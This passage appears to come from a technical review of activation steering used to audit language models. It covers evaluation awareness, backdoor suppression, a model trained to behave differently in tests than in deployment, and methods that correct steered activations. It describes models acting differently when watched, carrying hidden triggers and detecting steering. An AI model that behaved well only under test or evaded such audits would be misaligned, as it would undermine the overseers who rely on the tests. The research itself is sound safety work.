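| Large effect | Small | Small | Something specific to the target vector affects behavior |
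| Large | Large | Small | The model is sensitive to many natural differences, or the unrelated vectors overlap with awareness |
| Large | Large | Large | General disturbance |
| Small | Small | Small | Behavior doesn't depend on awareness, or steering failed to suppress it |

Random vectors are the weakest control. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that models respond more sharply to changes along contrastive directions than along random ones, so two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. A target that outperforms only random vectors may simply point in a direction the model is sensitive to.

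A comment on *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* reports such a comparison. Without steering, the model scored 19 on a measure of power-seeking. The original vector raised this to 33, a version limited to the evaluator raised it to 42, and a version limited to the grading criterion lowered it to 13. A random vector with the same coefficient gave 24 and changed none of the six scores by more than 5 points. The target vectors clearly had more effect than the random vector, but without vectors built from unrelated contrasts, one can't tell whether the subject of grading was responsible.

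Comparison with random vectors can still show that a method doesn't work. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tried to switch off backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behavior) in 16 models. A direction built from six general questions worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor doesn't know the trigger.

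Researchers have also found that steering in random or harmless-looking directions can make models comply with dangerous requests they would otherwise refuse. An increase in misbehavior is therefore informative only if it exceeds what the controls produce.

The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. If a target vector were no different from n unrelated ones, it would still have the largest effect with probability 1/(n + 1). That probability is 9% with ten controls and 5% with 19. Auditors who try several target vectors and report the best should compare it with the best of an equal number of controls.

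The evidence is stronger when several target latents have an effect. Suppose five of ten target latents caused misbehavior and none of ten random latents did. If both groups were equally likely to cause misbehavior, all five would be targets about 1.6% of the time. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, however, several target latents represented closely related ideas about fiction and fantasy, so they would not count as independent tests.

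Steering strength complicates all of these comparisons. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* found that the range of usable strengths shrank as models grew. It suggests that steering against a clearly known fact may do more damage than steering against a vague suspicion. If so, suppressing evaluation awareness could get more disruptive as models become surer they are being tested. Auditors also need to check written answers for damage, since Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss it.

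### A model whose deployment behavior is known

Even the most favorable control results don't show that a steered model behaves as it would in deployment. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* by training a model whose behavior they knew in both tests and deployment.

They trained the model to adopt a harmless habit of writing type hints (notes in Python code about what kind of data a function expects) during tests but not in deployment. They first continued its pretraining on two sets of documents. One set described the model as having this habit, and the other described it as recognizing a particular cue as a sure sign of a test. They then reinforced type hints in test settings with *expert iteration*, which repeatedly samples a model's answers and trains it on the best ones. The resulting model wrote more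 type hints in tests than in deployment.

Steering made the model write code in tests as it would in deployment, even when the cue was present. The researchers had built the steering vector from the original model, before the extra training, so the vector couldn't simply have encoded the new habit. An auditor could likewise build a vector from an earlier version of a model, provided the awareness direction survived later training.

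This is a more direct check than measuring how typical the edited activations are. The auditor mainly cares whether the steered model behaves as the model does in deployment, and here the researchers could compare the two behaviors, even though no prompt is likely to produce the edited activations exactly.

Steering could still produce a matching result for the wrong reason. Type hints are optional, so an edit that weakened the effects of the new training in general would also reduce them. Hua reports in his online notes that steering in the opposite direction made models from the same project show test behavior on deployment prompts. Weakened training wouldn't explain that, but a vector that directly encouraged or discouraged type hints might.

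It is also unclear how far the result applies to models like Claude. The researchers taught their model an explicit rule linking tests to one behavior, and a single vector may be enough to break such a link. Anthropic suspects that evaluation awareness and the tendency to behave well are both complex and involve many directions. Removing type hints is also a much smaller change than getting a well-trained model to commit blackmail, which several safeguards unrelated to tests may prevent.

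A model might also recognize the steering itself. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that models trained to report steering gradually rotate many different injected vectors toward one shared direction as they process them. The researchers conclude that evaluators should not assume steering goes unnoticed. If a model detects steering meant to hide a test, it could take the steering as evidence that it is being tested.

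### Prompts as an alternative

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers trained another model to output a marker when it recognizes a test, then compared steering with prompts. Telling the model in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker on every dataset. Telling it that it was deployed worked much less well, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated. Even the best steering vectors were less effective than prompts.

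A prompt produces only natural activations, so it can't trigger a pathway that no input reaches. But a capable model may not believe what the prompt says, and an auditor who sees no change in behavior can't tell whether the model disbelieved the prompt or would have behaved the same way anyway.

Auditors can change the test instead of trying to persuade the model that it is real. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Deleting instructions that told the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. But deleting them may also change behavior by making the model think less about whether an action is wrong. An auditor could give the steered model the original prompt and the unsteered model the edited one, then check whether they misbehave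 in the same scenarios. If only the steered model misbehaves, that makes it more likely that the misbehavior is an artifact of steering.

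## Pulling edited activations back toward natural ones

If steering does damage because the edited activations are atypical, making them more typical should undo some of the damage. Luo, Feng and colleagues tested this in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) with the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), a second network that learns what a language model's activations look like and then corrects edited ones. Other researchers try to prevent the damage by steering along curves that follow natural activations instead of straight lines.

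### Learning what activations look like

The GLP is a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic examples. Luo and colleagues trained it on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model processing FineWeb, a large collection of web text. They trained GLPs of four sizes for Llama 1B and one for Llama 8B.

Training first rescales the activations so that each entry has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It then mixes an activation x with random noise ε:

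z = (1 − t)x + tε

Here t is a random number between 0 (the clean activation) and 1 (pure noise). The network learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the activation to the noise, given z and t. To generate a new activation, the GLP starts from pure noise and takes many small steps against the predicted direction until t reaches 0. It processes each token's activation separately, without the text or neighbouring tokens as input.

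### The Fréchet distance

To check the results, Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 generated activations with 50,000 real ones using the Fréchet distance. This measure uses only the mean m and the covariance C of each set. Its usual formula is:

FD = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

In one dimension, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Two samples of real activations differ slightly by chance, so the value between them is about the lowest we should expect for edited activations.

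| Compared with real activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations (floor) | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |
| Activations generated by the GLP | 0.53–0.68 | 5.93 |

On Llama 1B, the GLP's generated activations came much closer to the floor than the SAE reconstructions, even though the GLP started from noise and the SAE from real activations. On Llama 8B, both were far above the floor and the gap between them was modest. The comparison may favour the GLP, because it was trained on data from the same dataset as the test activations, while other groups had trained the SAEs.

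These figures show that SAE reconstructions differ from natural activations as a group, even when every code comes from real text. They don't show which reconstructions are unusual or whether the difference matters for what the later layers compute. A low score is also weak evidence that activations are natural. Random points from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations would score about as well as real activations, but in GPT-2 such points had no plateaus.

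Luo and colleagues also replaced activations in Llama 8B with imperfect copies and measured how much the model's next-token loss increased. The GLP made its copies by mixing each activation with an equal share of noise and then removing the noise. These copies increased the loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for the SAE reconstructions, which Luo and colleagues suggest are less natural. But the GLP's copies may also do less harm because they are more accurate, since 4,096 half-noised numbers may preserve more detail than a sparse code does.

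### Adding noise to a steered activation

The GLP corrects a steered activation with the same procedure. Noise hides small irregularities but leaves larger features visible, and the GLP then replaces the hidden detail with detail typical of real activations. More noise allows more correction but erases more of the edit. Luo and colleagues set t to 0.5 and removed the noise in 20 steps.

A simple case shows how much of an edit survives. Suppose natural values along one direction follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and an edit moves the value to a distance a from the mean. With t at 0.5, a perfect prior would return a value at a distance of

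s(a + ε) / √(s² + 1)

where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The correction keeps about 10% of the displacement if s is 0.1, 71% if s is 1, and 95% if s is 3. It therefore removes most of a change along directions in which activations hardly vary, and keeps most of a change along directions in which they vary a lot.

Corrected activations can still be far from typical. When s is 1, a value edited to 10 standard deviations from the mean is still about 7 away after correction. Real activations aren't normally distributed, and a prior that had learned their true shape might correct more. But extreme edits are also unlike anything in the GLP's training data, so its corrections are least reliable for them.

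In the two-latent example from the first section, natural activations form an L, and the search returns the unnatural code (10, 10). A prior that had learned the L would tend to move this activation to the end of one arm, near (10, 0) or (0, 10), depending on the random noise. The corrected activation would be typical, but it would lose one of the two latents the researcher wanted.

### Five hundred SAE directions

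Luo and colleagues tested the correction on 500 randomly chosen decoder directions from an SAE for Llama 8B. They varied the length of the steering vector from 0.2 to 2 times that of an average activation and had the model respond to five instructions per direction. A language model scored each response from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well it matched the latent's published description.

Stronger steering generally brings out more of the concept but makes the text less fluent. With the correction, text was more fluent at the same concept score and expressed more of the concept at the same fluency. For example, when steered with a latent described as being about scientific testing methods, the model repeated "the determination of the method for" over and over without the correction, but wrote a readable sentence about an invented "National Association of Official Testing Methods" with it.

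Steering with a latent might fail because the decoder direction doesn't produce the concept that the encoder detects, or because the edit pushes the activation into a region that the later layers handle badly. The GLP has no access to the latent's description, so it can't repair a mismatch between encoder and decoder. Its success therefore suggests that some failures come from atypical activations.

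The researchers compared the methods across a range of strengths, so a weaker edit wouldn't explain the improvement. When they steered Llama 1B toward positive sentiment, priors trained with more computation gave better results, as one would expect if the benefit came from modeling activations accurately. The correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as an average activation.

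The corrected text still had serious problems. In one example, a user asked what to do on a trip to Okinawa while the researchers amplified a latent for changes in data or statistics. The corrected response was a series of remarks about temperatures, most of them around 25 degrees, with no suggestions for the trip. Overall, corrected responses at this steering strength scored only 0.65 out of 2 for fluency. The concept and fluency scores didn't measure whether a response answered the question.

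### Steering around a curve

The GLP repairs an activation after a straight-line edit. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) instead edits activations along a path that stays near natural ones. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer. The seven averages formed a loop in the order of the week, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve through them.

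They fitted another curve to the probabilities the model gave to each day and to all other words combined. This curve was also a loop, because the model gives most of its remaining probability to days close to the right answer. They did the same for months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. Letters and ages have no cycle, so their curves have two ends.

A straight line between two points on a loop cuts across the middle. If the days were evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be 0.78 from the nearest point on the circle, so it wouldn't be close to any day even though both endpoints are natural averages.

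The researchers steered from one average to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. On the curve, the model's answer typically moved through the days in order. On the straight line, it often jumped between nonadjacent days, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day.

To measure how natural the outputs were, they calculated the distance from each output distribution p to the closest distribution q on the output curve:

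d = −log Σ_i √(p_i q_i)

The distance is zero when p and q are identical. The table shows the total along each path. It also shows how well each way of measuring distances between unedited activations correlated with distances along the output curve.

| Task | Total distance from natural outputs, curve / straight line | Correlation with output distances, curve / straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.99 / 0.89 |
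| Months | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.89 / 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.999 / 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.999 / 0.36 |

The paper's appendix describes a flaw in the steering comparison. Steering along the curve changed only the 64 directions in which activations varied most and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. Straight-line steering replaced the whole activation with a point between two averages, deleting anything specific to the prompt. Some of the difference in the outputs may come from this deletion rather than the shape of the path. The correlations don't have this problem, since they involve no edits.

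Wurgaft and colleagues extended the method to surfaces. They gave the model long sequences of words produced by a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid, in which each square had its own word. The model's activations formed a curved version of the grid from the sequence alone, and the researchers could steer the predicted position along either axis with little effect on the other.

The researchers also tested a small video model that predicts how a car moves on a hill. Halfway along a straight path, the predicted frames showed a blurred or ambiguous car, while the curved path moved the car smoothly up the hill. These frames are better evidence than the experiment's numerical match between activations and "behaviour", because the researchers calculated the behaviour from an activation's distances to the averages for each position, which built in some agreement.

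### Searching for activations that give natural outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a natural sequence of outputs and using gradients to search for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path followed the activation curve fairly well, with an R² of 0.77 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the R² was only 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line.

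This is some evidence that optimization can find natural activations when its target is a natural output. But the search was limited in ways that favored natural activations. It could change only 32 directions, all among those in which natural activations varied most. In three of the four tasks, the researchers also penalized unusual lengths to keep the optimizer from using what they call a "high-norm shortcut". Apparently, very long activations can also produce natural-looking outputs. A search over thousands of latents without such limits would have more shortcuts available.

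Fitting the curves also requires knowing the order of the days or letters in advance. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) avoided this requirement by training a network to predict how much the model's outputs would differ between two activations. Their paths gave more natural outputs than the earlier methods on weekdays and months, but less natural ones on letters and ages. They acknowledge that the comparison is unequal, because their method replaced the whole activation while the others changed only 64 directions. They claim only that a smooth approximation to the surface of natural activations can be useful, not that a true smooth surface exists.

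For broader traits, curved steering has had mixed success. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) maps activations into a space where certain curves become straight lines, steers there and maps the result back. On multiple-choice questions, this increased the probability that Llama 3.2 1B would choose a power-seeking answer by up to 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight-line steering. But when the goal was to make the same model's written answers rude, curved steering raised a rudeness score by 26 points and straight-line steering raised it by 86. A larger effect also doesn't show that the activations were more natural, since an unnatural edit can be very effective.

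### A straight line between two beliefs

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, a task where the correct output is known exactly. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one had roughly the right mean and spread. As the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the spread held at 100, the activations followed a curve.

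The researchers then steered activations for a mean of 300 toward those for a mean of 700. They meant to change only the mean, but steering along a straight line also raised the predicted spread well beyond 100 by the time the predicted mean reached 500. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to 100.

Sarfati and colleagues describe the straight path as leaving the natural surface, but the straight edit might have moved the activation to a natural state of uncertainty that wasn't part of the reference curve. In another of their experiments, the numbers in the prompt switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, while its spread widened and took about 300 numbers to recover. The unedited model therefore also produces broad predictions between the two means when the evidence conflicts. To test whether the edit reached such a state,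 one could measure the distance from the steered activations to those the model computes just after a switch.

### Typical at one token

Better fluency after correction is good evidence that atypical activations cause some of the damage from steering, but it doesn't show that the corrected activations are natural. The GLP models each token's activation separately, so it can't detect a combination of activations that no text produces. It could turn an edited activation into one that is ordinary for a French recipe, even if the surrounding text is an English contract.

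The correction may also have lost part of the intended edit or added something else. The GLP for Llama 8B has 3.4 billion parameters and fills in whatever the noise has hidden. If the corrected text is fluent, some of that fluency may come from details the GLP supplied, which would make the experiment less informative about the original edit. Luo and colleagues suggest giving the GLP the clean activation as an additional input to preserve more information.

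*UniSteer* (2026) preserves information differently, using a generative model that also takes a written description as input. It runs the original activation backward toward noise under a description of the original, then forward under a description of the target. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how far back it goes, and so how much of the original it replaces.

A corrected activation may still work through an unnatural pathway, even if it is typical and keeps the whole edit, because distance from natural activations was a poor guide to the pathways that Liu and Chen planted. By the formula for normally distributed values, the correction should protect against planted units that respond to directions in which natural activations vary little, but not against units that respond to directions in which they vary a lot. Running the correction on the models with planted pathways would test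 this prediction.

An optimized code poses a further problem, because the 500 directions in Luo and colleagues' test were a random sample, not chosen to exploit the later layers or the GLP. A researcher could add the GLP's loss to a search over latent values to steer it towards typical activations. But the search might then find atypical activations that still have a low GLP loss, just as the search for natural outputs had to be kept away from very long activations.

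### States that are rare on the web

A prior trained on web text learns how common an activation is, not whether the model can produce it. The GLP's training data excluded the special token at the start of each text and everything after the first 2,048 tokens. A model processing a very long conversation computes activations missing from that data, though they are reachable by definition.

Even states that occur in the data are at risk of being pulled toward common ones if they are rare and resemble them. Suppose one activation in a million belongs to a rare state, which would be about a thousand of the billion in the training set. Suppose also that the rare state and a common one are each a single point, a distance D apart in the GLP's rescaled units. With t at 0.5, the evidence in the noisy activation favours the correct state over the common one by D²/2 on average, in natural-log units.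 This must exceed 13.8 to outweigh odds of a million to one, so D must be greater than about 5.3.

An average Llama 8B activation has a length of about 64 in these units. The correction would therefore probably preserve a rare state that is very different from those that ordinary text produces, but it could change a less distinctive rare state into a similar, more common one.

This matters for safety tests because the states auditors care about may be rare and subtle. Web text contains few examples of an AI model that suspects it is being tested, or that has just read a backdoor trigger. Correcting the model's activations could weaken its suspicion even without a steering vector, so the auditor might credit the steering with a change the correction caused.

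*Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) found an effect of this kind in models that generate proteins. The correction alone shifted the property being steered, so the researchers subtracted that shift when reporting results for each steering direction. An auditor could do the same after measuring the correction's effect with the steering strength set to zero. Training the prior on conversations like those in the test would also help, but the auditor would then be deciding which of the model's states count as natural.
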